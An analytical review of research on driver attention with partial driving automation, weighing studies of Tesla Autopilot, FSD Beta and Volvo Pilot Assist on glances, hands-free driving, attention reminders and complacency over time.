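*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested whether the kind of mistake matters. Its 48 participants drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking that missed hazards, worked perfectly or raised false alarms. Participants whose systems were less sensitive, and so missed more hazards, were more vigilant and performed better when a potentially fatal failure occurred.

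This is the best experimental support for the imperfection hypothesis, but it supports only a narrow version. The benefit came from braking systems that tended to miss hazards, and a system can also be imperfect by braking for nothing. It makes sense that people watch for hazards after seeing the car overlook some, but they have no such reason to watch if the car errs by being too cautious.

The researchers also varied how much of the driving the car did. Drivers performed significantly worse with more automation, whichever way the braking erred. As Tesla's systems have improved, they have usually missed fewer hazards and done more of the driving, and these results suggest that both changes should make drivers worse at stepping in. The researchers called the vehicles in their braking experiment Level 3, but participants had to monitor the system for failures, so their task was closer to an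 Autopilot driver's than the label suggests. A simulator drive is much shorter than a year of commuting, so it can't show how long the extra vigilance would last once the mistakes became rare.

Frequent failures don't make drivers notice everything, either. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, in which drivers had to deal with an event about once every three minutes. That is roughly three times as often as the Tesla owners in the MIT study met a tricky disengagement at motorway speed. Participants reacted quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car braking ahead, but they often failed to react when the automation stopped working at low speed.

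In the first experiment, for example, the car slowed to 11 km/h approaching a red light, and the automation switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The driver then had about four to six and a half seconds to stop the car from rolling through the light. That should have been plenty of time for someone expecting failures, although the participants also had to press buttons when shapes changed on the screen, which would have taken some of their attention. Unlike the MIT owners, they couldn't take over early when they felt uneasy.

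The quick reactions to obvious events fit the hypothesis. De Winter and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used rare failures, perhaps one per session, and found severely delayed responses, especially from people busy with another task. But those studies differed in other ways too, and neither of the two experiments varied how often the automation failed.

Mistakes also may not reduce trust. Murat Dikmen, in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, surveyed early Tesla adopters and found that automation failures were common, but that drivers still had high trust in the system and felt comfortable dealing with the failures. They may have been comfortable because they were watching closely, or because many harmless failures had led them to conclude that failures were generally harmless.

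### Relaxed on Autopilot, tense on the Beta

In October 2020, Tesla began giving selected owners a test version of Full Self-Driving, known as FSD Beta. It extended automated steering and speed control to city streets and made many more mistakes than ordinary Autopilot. Most of these owners also had Autopilot, so they could compare how they supervised a fairly dependable system and an undependable one.

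Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). The users were 43 years old on average, and 91 percent were men. All had access to Autopilot, and 82 percent also had FSD Beta. On average, they had used Autopilot for about 27 months and FSD Beta for about eight. The table shows how many people described each change.

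| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency, with eyes off the road | 46 | None listed |
| A wandering mind, or nodding off | 15 | None listed |
| Driving hands-free | 21 | 2 |
| Lower workload | 73 | None listed |
| Higher workload | None listed | 25 |
| Greater awareness of their surroundings | 47 | None listed |

Some accounts of Autopilot are alarming. One driver claimed to have gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another took 15 to 20 seconds at a time to answer emails. Drivers using the Beta, by contrast, described gripping the wheel and compared the experience to supervising a student driver or a drunk toddler. One counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip, about 16 times as many per mile as the owners in the MIT study averaged on early Autopilot.

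*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), a second paper from the same interviews, sorts the reasons for disengagements. It lists the driver's anticipation of a failure as a reason with the Beta but not with Autopilot. In the MIT study, by contrast, annotators judged nine out of ten responses on early Autopilot to be anticipatory. The imperfection hypothesis would predict this difference if Autopilot had improved by 2022 and the Beta had replaced it as the system drivers distrusted. However, the contrast is only suggestive because the two studies used such different methods.

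The interviews also show that a mistake doesn't always make a driver more attentive. One driver admitted trusting Autopilot too much at first, then hit some debris and was frightened into paying attention. Another was talking on a familiar road when the car ran over a large block of Styrofoam that neither the driver nor the car had detected. This driver had already used Autopilot on that road so often that they had become less attentive.

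Even a mistake that keeps drivers alert can prepare them for the wrong kind of error. Tesla drivers complained of phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply for no reason. Nordhoff and De Winter connect it with Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone. Some drivers told Nordhoff and colleagues that they kept a foot over the accelerator instead of the brake to respond to phantom braking. These drivers were alert to the car's errors, but their foot was over the wrong pedal if the car next missed an obstacle. This is a plausible reason why false alarms would not help drivers as missed hazards did in the simulator.

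### How much can the interviews support?

Drivers' admissions of complacency with Autopilot are easier to believe than their assurances about the Beta. People have little reason to invent embarrassing habits, though a few may have been boasting, so the 46 accounts of complacency are good evidence that it was not rare. They don't show that 45 percent of Tesla owners were complacent, because the researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and some of the 46 drivers may have been describing the risk of complacency more than their own behaviour. In addition, one researcher coded all the interviews.

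Drivers had reason to describe themselves as vigilant with the Beta. Tesla had chosen many of them for their high safety scores, warned them that the car could do "the wrong thing at the worst time", and collected driving data to check that they were still eligible. The interviewers also asked drivers to describe differences between the two systems, which could have encouraged them to exaggerate those differences. People can't report hazards they failed to notice, so the 47 who felt more aware of their surroundings on Autopilot may have been right or may just have been relaxed.

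One driver told the researchers about nodding off on empty highways while "using FSD", although the researchers classified the account under Autopilot. Drivers used the product names loosely, so this driver may not have been using the Beta. Still, the account is a reason not to treat the blank cells in the table as proof that nobody became complacent with the Beta.

The interviews also cannot separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of the road. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways and the Beta in town, where they would have to watch more closely even without automation. One driver who claimed to give the Beta 200 percent attention and Autopilot 80 percent explained that there was little to pay attention to when the car was going straight. The drivers had also had less than a third as much time to get used to the Beta as to Autopilot. A better test would compare the two systems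 on the same roads, or follow the same drivers before and after an update that removed a common error.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) also describes complacent Tesla drivers, but it reanalyses the same 103 interviews, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

The Beta's mistakes may have kept its drivers alert, but nineteen people said that it made driving more stressful. One took breaks from using it and drove manually when they didn't want to think. An undependable system may therefore have attentive drivers partly because drivers who want to relax switch it off. That is good self-regulation, but it makes the system least useful to the people it was meant to help.

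### Learning the limits by crossing them

The MIT team's other explanation is exploration. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla’s Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reported that as soon as Tesla released Autopilot, owners went out, took their hands off the wheel and waited to see how far the car would get. Some later testers were more careful. One Beta driver tested routes at 6:30 on a Sunday morning, when nobody was around.

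But much of the use outside the operational design domain wasn't a test. Forty-eight of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described using Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for, such as city streets, roundabouts and unmarked roads. Their reasons included curiosity, overtrust and not knowing where the system was supposed to work. One driver had not realised that Autopilot was meant for highways.

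Drivers who explore what Autopilot can do can also draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose Autopilot fails at a particular kind of junction once in 200 attempts, and a driver tries it there 50 times. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − 1/200)⁵⁰, or about 78 percent, so most such drivers would conclude that Autopilot can handle the junction. One interviewee reported noticing "very quickly" that Autopilot also worked on roads other than freeways. Koopman warns that such success leads people to think the official limits are too conservative.

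The drivers who do see a failure learn something useful, but they learn it on public roads, where pedestrians and other motorists bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. The lesson may not last, either. Nordhoff and De Winter found that new software releases led Beta users to test the system's limits again or to stop using it for a while. These users were right to be cautious, because an update can remove a fault they had learned to expect and introduce another elsewhere.

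Koopman would have the car enforce its own operational design domain, since a driver can't be expected to judge exactly when lane markings have become too faded or haze has become fog. Drivers would then have fewer chances to learn where the system fails, but they would need that knowledge in many fewer situations. Fridman's display could teach them about the remaining limits before an error occurs. The evidence that owners benefited from exploring is too weak to justify leaving them to find the limits themselves.

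### From early Autopilot to supervised self-driving

Tesla's successor to the Beta, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still a Level 2 system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it as end-to-end, meaning that it turns camera images into driving mostly with a trained model, while earlier software relied more on rules written by engineers. By early 2026 owners had driven billions of miles with it, and Tesla had extended it to Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left.

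Mileage doesn't show how often drivers have to intervene. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* describes the technology as improving rapidly but cites recent work by AAA, the American motoring organisation, suggesting that drivers of Level 2 systems still have to step in regularly. Supervised self-driving may be somewhere in the middle of the stop-sign table, but confirming that would require knowing both how often it fails and how often its drivers catch the failures.

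Since the MIT study, Tesla has also added camera-based monitoring and a system of strikes for inattention, and a recall in December 2023 increased the alerts in more than two million cars. Reminders can change behaviour even without better cameras. Mueller and colleagues followed newcomers for a month with a 2020 Model 3 and found that they responded to reminders faster and had fewer lockouts over time.

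Drivers can still get around a camera. Koopman mentions sunglasses that hide the eyes and phones held above the steering wheel, so that the driver seems to be watching the road. InsideEVs describes a TikTok video of a driver asleep with his feet on the dashboard while the car drove itself on a highway. One video can't establish how common this is, but it shows that monitoring didn't prevent it that time. A camera is also less able to detect a wandering mind. One of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed was listening to music and didn't realise they had reached the exit until the car began to take it.

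The drivers are different too. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* gives conflicting figures for the share of new American cars with Level 2 systems in 2022, 46.5 percent and 85 percent, but either would mean that partial automation had spread far beyond the enthusiasts who volunteered for the MIT study.

If the imperfection hypothesis is correct, the people who gripped the wheel with the Beta in 2022 should have relaxed as it improved, much as they already had with Autopilot. Recent studies are poorly suited to testing this. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* relied on interviews, which can't establish how often people look away, and Wang and Zhou's recordings don't show the driver.

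Drivers should become less attentive as the software improves and more attentive as monitoring improves, but the size of each effect in Tesla's current cars is unknown. Drivers in the MIT study disengaged Autopilot near a tricky situation about every nine miles, and no camera warned them if they looked away. The study is therefore weak evidence that today's drivers are vigilant, and the complacency that Autopilot users described in 2022 is only somewhat better evidence that they aren't.

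## Where did drivers look, and where were their hands?

The MIT cameras filmed each driver's face and body, and researchers at MIT's AgeLab later used the recordings to measure where Tesla drivers looked and what they did with their hands. Drivers looked away from the road more, and for longer at a time, with Autopilot on than after they took over. In 2021 news sites reported this as proof that Tesla drivers become inattentive, two years after Fridman's team called them functionally vigilant.

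Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer wrote the later papers. Of the four, only Mehler and Reimer were also Fridman's co-authors on the 2019 journal article about MIT-AVT that Yang and colleagues cite for their data. So the less flattering results came from a group that included two people who had helped to build the dataset, not from a rival group.

### Three papers from one set of recordings

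*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers' gaze and grip on the wheel before and after takeovers, but only those the driver chose to make. Yang and colleagues, who cite the paper, describe such takeovers as much more common than those the car initiates, and normally less critical for safety.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), the paper that made the news, used 290 non-critical highway disengagements, all initiated by the driver. Each clip covered 20 seconds with Autopilot on and the 10 seconds after it went off, according to a law firm's summary, *New MIT study shows Tesla drivers were less attentive while using Autopilot*. That adds up to about 97 minutes with Autopilot on and 48 minutes with it off.

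The third paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), covered Autopilot use from engagement to disengagement. It appears to be the AgeLab presentation on 16 Tesla owners that Felts summarised. With Autopilot on, the owners took longer and more frequent glances away from the road and drove hands-free more often.

AgeLab coders label every frame of the video, 30 per second, by where the driver is looking: the road, the instrument cluster behind the wheel, the mirrors and side windows, or "down and centre stack", which covers the driver's lap and the central touchscreen. They also record whether the driver has two hands, one hand or no hands on the wheel.

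Labelling where a driver glances is more objective than judging whether a response was prompt, as Fridman's annotators had to do, but the labels don't show why the driver looked there. Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds* quotes the researchers as saying that glances down and to the centre stack "were presumably non-driving related". Some of those drivers were probably checking the map. A driver whose eyes are on the road may also be thinking about something else.

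### Eyes before and after a takeover

According to the team's 2021 work, drivers looked at the road 64 percent of the time with Autopilot on and 76 percent of the time when they drove manually. In an average minute, they looked elsewhere for about 22 seconds on Autopilot and 14 seconds without it.

Morando and colleagues also found that with Autopilot on, drivers made fewer off-road glances related to driving, such as those to the mirrors, so these can't account for the extra time spent looking away from the road. Glances down and to the centre stack were the most frequent and the longest, and 22 percent of them lasted more than two seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 58 metres in two seconds.

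The length of glances at the road hardly changed. Together with the shares above, this gives a rough idea of how much longer drivers looked away. If a driver alternates between looking at the road and looking elsewhere, then:

time away ÷ time on the road = average spell away ÷ average spell on the road

The ratio of time spent looking away from the road to time spent looking at it was 36/64, or 0.56, on Autopilot and 24/76, or 0.32, in manual driving. If spells looking at the road were equally long in both conditions, the average spell looking away was about 1.8 times as long on Autopilot. Single glances were not necessarily 1.8 times as long, because a spell can contain several, for example from the touchscreen to the mirror. The difference in ratios explains why the researchers pointed out that drivers had not compensated with longer looks ahead.

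The ten seconds after a takeover are an unusual sample of manual driving, though, because drivers often take over when they are about to make a manoeuvre. In the takeovers Yang and colleagues analysed, drivers who left the highway after an uneventful takeover did so 22 seconds later on average, and those who braked did so after 15 seconds. People preparing for an exit probably watch the road more closely than people driving manually in the middle of a long journey. Stapel and colleagues had the same problem when they compared automated driving with manual driving that drivers had chosen.

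The comparison with the moments after a takeover may therefore exaggerate the effect of Autopilot. But the clips could also understate it, because they show the last 20 seconds before the driver decided to take control, when many drivers must already have been thinking about the road ahead. Drivers may have looked away more in the middle of a long stretch on Autopilot.

### What the glance model adds

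The 2021 paper used these observations to build a model that simulates a driver's gaze as a sequence of glances. The model determines how long a glance at a given place lasts and where the driver looks next. A simulated driver might look at the road for three seconds, at the touchscreen for 1.4 seconds, at the road again and then at a mirror. Autopilot changes both the durations and the order.

Morando and colleagues estimated the durations and the transitions with Bayesian generalised linear mixed models. For durations, a simple model of this type looks like this:

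*g*(expected duration) = baseline + effect of place + effect of Autopilot + driver's own deviation

The function *g*, often a logarithm, puts durations on a scale where these effects can be added. The last term makes the model "mixed". It allows for some people habitually taking longer glances than others, so that the habits of one owner who supplied many clips aren't mistaken for an effect of Autopilot. Because the model is Bayesian, the researchers obtained a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single best estimate, which is useful with less than two and a half hours of data.

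The main improvement over the raw percentages is that the length of glances is separated from their order. A driver who looks at a phone for six seconds without a break and one who looks at it six times for a second each spend the same time looking away, but the first is much more likely to miss a car braking ahead. Morando, Victor and Dozza had previously developed a model with a similar purpose in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour in manual and automated naturalistic driving*, using eye-tracking data to describe how drivers switch their gaze between the road and other things.

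Engineers could also use the simulation to test an alert that sounds after three seconds of looking away, by checking how often it would go off in thousands of simulated drives. The researchers proposed using the model in this way, to set targets for systems that manage drivers' attention and as a reference for safety assessments.

The model reproduced the glance pattern in the recordings, which is a check on the model but adds no evidence about drivers. Its output is based on the same 290 clips, however long the simulation runs. None of those clips was critical, so the model can't show where drivers look when something goes wrong.

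### Ten commuters in a Model S

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The effect of partial automation on driver attention*, found a similar pattern in a separate sample. Ten people drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their daily commute along a busy interstate. The University of Iowa researchers told them to use Autopilot on the interstate as much as they felt comfortable, and coded their glances from video. A Toyota research centre funded the work.

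Drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel, where the Model S shows speed and the state of Autopilot. About half of their off-road time therefore went to a display that a supervising driver needs to check, which is a reason not to treat all off-road time alike.

With the automation on, drivers' single off-road glances were longer. So was the longest total time they spent looking away during a series of glances in quick succession. If a driver reads a message in three 1.5-second looks, briefly checking the road between them, the total is 4.5 seconds, but a count of single glances over two seconds would miss it.

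Gaspar and Carney suggested that automation may make drivers more willing to take unusually long "outlier" glances. These are more worrying than a small increase in the average, since a driver can miss the whole beginning of an emergency during one. A study of ten people driving for a week can't show how common such glances are among owners, and the drivers had little time to get used to the car. But the study makes it less likely that the AgeLab result came only from the habits of Tesla enthusiasts or from using the moments after a takeover as the comparison.

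### Hands

The increase in hands-free driving is less surprising, since eleven of the twelve Warwickshire drivers had let go of the wheel for at least a minute. Coding hand positions from video also captures short hands-free spells that a count of attention reminders misses.

Drivers who take their hands off the wheel may still be watching the road, but they can be slower to respond. MIT-AVT also recorded 14 people driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise. When the system handed steering back, drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to resume control, and those with at least one hand on it took 1.8 seconds. The 0.6-second difference is more than half of the one-second limit that Fridman's annotators reportedly used. But it may overstate the delay in a Tesla emergency, because Super Cruise kept the car in its lane until the driver steered, so drivers had less need to hurry.

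After the Cadillac system stopped steering and drivers had to take over, the share of their glances directed at the road fell from 80 to 69 percent, because they looked at the instrument cluster, presumably to find out what had happened. The Tesla drivers watched the road more after taking over, probably because they had chosen the moment and already knew why. So the share of time spent looking at the road is an imperfect measure of how engaged a driver is.

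### Headlines from September 2021

Some coverage of the glance model claimed far more than the model could support. Screenshot's *New MIT study confirms Tesla’s autopilot is indeed unsafe* has the least accurate headline. The researchers had studied uneventful takeovers, which provide no direct evidence about crashes. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by CleanTechnica, that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation must pay to match the safety of a conventional car. Without that threshold, the glance data can't show whether Autopilot is safe.

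Other outlets reported what drivers believed. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* wrote that owners had "blind faith" in the technology. Smith (2021) gave a cause in the headline, *Tesla drivers are 'inattentive' when using Autopilot because they have 'incorrect expectations'*. But coding where people look doesn't show what they expect from the car. A TechCrunch passage that Screenshot reproduced was more careful, saying only that the behaviour "may be the result of misunderstanding" what Autopilot can do.

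A more sympathetic article, *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* (Loveday, 2021), overstated the size of the study by saying that the researchers had used about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving. Electrek reported that MIT had recorded Model S and Model X owners over nearly 500,000 miles. Those owners drove much of that distance without Autopilot. At 60 mph, the Autopilot portions of the 290 clips would cover about 97 miles. Engadget wrote about "FSD (full self-driving) Autopilot" as if it were one system, although the researchers had studied ordinary Autopilot on highways.

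The word "inattentive" is easier to defend. Morando and colleagues raised the concern in their introduction that drivers may become inattentive when using partial automation, and MIT News repeated CNN's description of Tesla drivers as more distracted with the system on. But the researchers also cautioned that looking away from the road does not automatically imply distraction or inattention, because that depends on the driving situation. A two-second look at the touchscreen on an empty, straight highway is different from the same look in a queue of braking cars.

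### Can drivers look away more and still respond in time?

That caution is also the best reason to think the glance results and the 2019 claim could both be right. They describe different moments. Fridman's annotators judged whether drivers responded in time to tricky situations, while the glance model describes where drivers looked around takeovers in which nothing critical happened. Drivers could have looked at the touchscreen whenever the road was quiet and still been watching the road when a tricky situation arose. This resembles the self-regulation in the 2019 definition, although that term covered choosing when and where to use Autopilot, not when to look away.

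To see how good the drivers' timing would have to be, suppose first that they had no sense of timing and that hazards began at random moments. Of every 100 glances down or to the centre stack, 22 lasted more than two seconds. The assumption most favourable to the drivers is that these 22 lasted barely over two seconds and the other 78 lasted exactly one, for a total of 122 seconds. During the first second of each long glance, or 22 seconds altogether, the driver won't look up for at least another second. So if a hazard begins during any of the 100 glances, there is at least an 18 percent chance (22/122) that the driver won't look up within a second.

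The calculation also depends on the share of driving time that such glances took up. No measured figure is used here, but a tenth is a modest assumption, because these glances were the most common and longest kind, and drivers looked away 36 percent of the time. If the share was a tenth, drivers would fail to look up within a second for about 1.8 percent of sudden hazards. A few might still react in time because they heard an alarm or noticed something at the edge of their vision, but most would be late by the annotators' standard.

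The expected number of late responses depends heavily on how many of the hazards were sudden. A bend or a line of slow traffic is visible for many seconds, so a driver who looks down for two seconds can still take over early. The number of rapid responses, about 390, is a reasonable guess at the number of sudden hazards in the MIT sample. The table shows how many late responses the annotators should have expected both if that guess is right and if every tricky situation was sudden.

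| Chance of looking down when a hazard begins | Expected late responses if 390 hazards were sudden | Expected late responses if all 8,682 were sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at any other time | 7 | 157 |
| Half as high | 3.5 | 78 |
| A tenth as high | 0.7 | 16 |
| A fiftieth as high | 0.1 | 3 |

By the rule of three, finding no late responses is compatible with an expected number of up to about three. If all the situations were sudden, drivers would need to have been about 50 times less likely than usual to look down just as one began, which is hard to believe. If only 390 were sudden, drivers would need to have been slightly less than half as likely as usual to look down, which seems well within most people's ability. The Utah commuters, who did fewer secondary tasks when they chose to drive manually, may have been taking similar care.

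So the two results are compatible if most tricky situations developed gradually and drivers tended to look away when little was happening. Both are plausible, and the first fits the annotators' judgement that drivers had anticipated nine out of ten situations.

The second condition needs a direct test. Coders could compare drivers' gaze in the ten seconds before a tricky situation with their gaze at other times on the same roads. If drivers time their glances well, they should look down less before the tricky situation, and ideally they should start looking up before the hazard is obvious. The MIT recordings would allow this comparison because the same face camera was running during the 8,729 tricky epochs, but the glance model would not, because it contains no critical events.

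A less reassuring possibility is that drivers who missed a hazard usually left Autopilot on. The annotators would never have seen those lapses, so the two results would also be compatible in that case.

The longer looks at a lap or a touchscreen also remain in some tension with the 2019 conclusion, quoted in The Drive, that over-trust did not appear to have significantly degraded drivers' vigilance. One would expect such looks from drivers who trust the system more than they trust themselves to multitask in manual driving. Judging whether they trusted it too much, or whether their vigilance suffered, requires knowing how much attention is enough, and CleanTechnica quoted the later researchers as calling that threshold unknown.

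Functional vigilance also includes detecting hazards, and a driver reading a message can't see a car braking ahead. For those two or three seconds the driver depends on Autopilot, the car's alarms or luck. The owners may have chosen these moments sensibly, but good timing offers little protection against some of the most dangerous highway hazards, such as debris falling from a lorry, because they give no warning.

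Volunteer bias is less of a problem for the glance results than for the 2019 claim, because unusually careful volunteers would lead the results to understate how much drivers look away. The glance data are therefore fairly strong evidence against the popular version of the MIT finding, that Tesla drivers watch the road as well with Autopilot as without it. They are weak evidence against the narrower claim about timely responses, because a driver who looks down while the road is empty may still look up in time.

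MIT News, summarising TechCrunch, says the researchers' goal was to promote systems that give drivers real-time feedback or adapt the automation to their level of attention. The researchers did not present their work as a case against partial automation. The glance data strengthen the case for such systems, since a camera can detect a driver's long look down at their lap while the road is still clear, which an annotator who sees only how the driver handled a tricky situation would miss.

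## Does attention slip as drivers get used to the system?

The best way to look for growing complacency is to follow the same drivers as they gain experience. Mueller and colleagues from the IIHS and MIT's AgeLab did this with 14 people new to partial automation, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. In the fourth week, they triggered more attention reminders than in the first, and around those reminders they took their hands off the wheel more and did more secondary tasks, but they let far fewer reminders escalate.

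### From a silent icon to a lockout

The 14 drivers, 12 of them men, were 25 to 58 years old. Before handing over the car, a researcher spent half an hour explaining it while parked and another hour on the road with the driver. The group then drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

Autopilot still monitored these drivers only through torque on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it went through four stages.

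| Stage | What the driver saw | Sound | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Kept driving |
| 2 | Red hands, faster flashing | One short tone | Kept driving |
| 3 | Red hands, still faster flashing | Two short tones | Kept driving |
| 4 | Large red hands in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip |

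The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about ten, while the fourth followed the third almost at once. Autopilot could skip stages, and in three cases it went straight from the silent icon to the lockout. A driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning one of its scroll buttons or pressing a stalk. In 126 cases drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

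Drivers stopped 98 percent of the reminders at the first stage. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

### What changed in four weeks

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
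| Time for a driver with no hands on the wheel to put one back | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Mueller and colleagues had suggested in advance that drivers might learn how long they could do other things before the car's response became unpleasant. Their lapses in supervision would then become more frequent but shorter, producing more first-stage reminders and fewer escalated ones. The counts fit that prediction.

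The annotators also coded the period from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. In periods with only a first-stage reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. When a reminder ended, drivers who let go again did so about a second sooner.

Drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time on tasks unrelated to driving in these epochs. These tasks included talking to passengers and hands-free calls, but tasks that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, were much more common. The reminders did little to interrupt unrelated tasks. Drivers spent an estimated 26 percent of their time on them before a first-stage reminder and 23 percent after it. Many drivers evidently nudged the wheel and carried on with what they were doing.

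In week 4, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulder, but 8 points less looking at the central display. Unless glances elsewhere changed a lot, the share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors hardly changed. The display shows the car's speed and the state of Autopilot as well as maps and music. Drivers may have been checking the system less, or the novelty of a large touchscreen may have worn off.

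The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road or mirrors fell from 77 percent before a first-stage reminder to 56 percent during it, mostly because they looked at the display. Over a three-second reminder, that is about 0.6 seconds less time looking at the road or mirrors.

### Learning, complacency or both?

The torque sensor did not always detect a driver's hands on the wheel. In just over half of the first-stage epochs that the annotators could code for hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Some of the escalations in the first week may therefore have come from newcomers who were holding the wheel and didn't understand what else they had to do. If so, part of the later decline came from drivers learning how to make the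 sensor register their hands.

Drivers were letting go of the wheel more, and learning of this kind could explain only part of the rise in the hands-free share of reminders. If drivers who hold the wheel learn to apply enough force, they stop triggering reminders, and hands-free drivers make up more of the sample. The table allows a rough check. In week 1, about 210 of the 262 reminders per 1,000 miles began with a hand on the wheel and 52 without. In week 4, the figures were about 142 and 189. If only the hands-on figure had changed, the hands-free share would have risen from 20 to 27 percent. It rose to 57 percent because hands-free reminders more than tripled.

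The average first-stage reminder became shorter, which suggests that drivers responded faster, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back on it in week 4 as in week 1. The time saved must have come from other responses, such as a nudge by a hand already on the wheel or a turn of the scroll button. Reminders also became more frequent, and the total time drivers spent being reminded rose slightly. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 970 seconds of reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 1,040 in week 4.

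One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others for the remaining four, so the fall from nine lockouts to one mostly reflects one person's behavior. It's still useful to know that someone this persistent could improve, and that there was such a driver among only 14 volunteers. In three of the 12 trips, this driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after the lockout, once within two seconds.

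The other trends may also depend on a few people. Drivers received an average of 276 reminders each, with a standard deviation of 381, so some received far more than others. The statistical model allowed each driver a different starting level but assumed that everyone changed at the same rate. The 15 to 38 percent confidence interval for the rise in first-stage reminders is therefore probably too narrow for predicting what another 14 drivers would do.

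Mueller and colleagues also coded only roughly an eighth of the time on Autopilot. The epochs add up to about 25 hours, while 12,161 miles at 60 mph would take just over 200 hours. Any lapse that triggered no reminder went uncoded unless it happened close to one. The study is good evidence that newcomers learn to drive hands-free between reminders, but it can't show how their attention changed over whole trips.

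Strayer and colleagues reported that reminders rose in the Utah study, but this adds little evidence because most of the cars also monitored only drivers' hands.

### Volvo drivers with and without the automation

An earlier trial by the IIHS and the AgeLab avoided some of these problems by coding entire stretches of highway driving, with and without automation. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They could use adaptive cruise control alone or Pilot Assist, which adds steering. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel.

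The widely quoted figures changed after publication. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The researchers then found errors in their video coding and recoded all the footage. The IIHS added a notice that raised the figures to more than three times and 17 times, and described both as changes since the beginning of the study.

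The second comparison in that notice seems to be wrong. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives the recoded results for the same ten people. In the second fortnight, the odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving, but 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight.

Both ratios come from very little driving. The analysis included only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist use in the first fortnight and one hour in the second, across ten drivers. They had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of that time in the first fortnight (about half a minute) and 6.2 percent in the second (just under four minutes). The 95 percent interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

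*Rinse and repeat* added two more groups, bringing the total to 29 drivers. Volvo had updated the software between groups, first to keep the steering active on more stretches of road and later to make the reminders more noticeable. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist |
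|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Getting used to the camera can't easily explain the changes in groups A and B, because manual driving did not change in the same way. In group A, visual-manual tasks increased by 13 percentage points with Pilot Assist and 5 points without it. In group B, they increased by 17 points with Pilot Assist and fell by 3 without it. Both results therefore suggest that drivers' behavior changed as they got used to the automation.

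But groups A and B used Pilot Assist for only 5.6 hours between them. Group B used it for about 36 minutes in its second fortnight, and drivers spent nearly nine of those minutes eating, grooming or doing similar tasks. A couple of drivers eating could have produced most of the increase. For group A, the interval for the change over time ran from slightly lower odds to 11 times higher, so chance could explain the change.

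Group C accounted for more than four-fifths of the Pilot Assist driving, and its drivers did not become more distracted over time. From the beginning, they spent about a third of their time with the system on doing visual-manual tasks, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually in the first two weeks. Much of their secondary activity was holding a phone, which the researchers counted as visual-manual even though someone holding a phone may be looking at the road.

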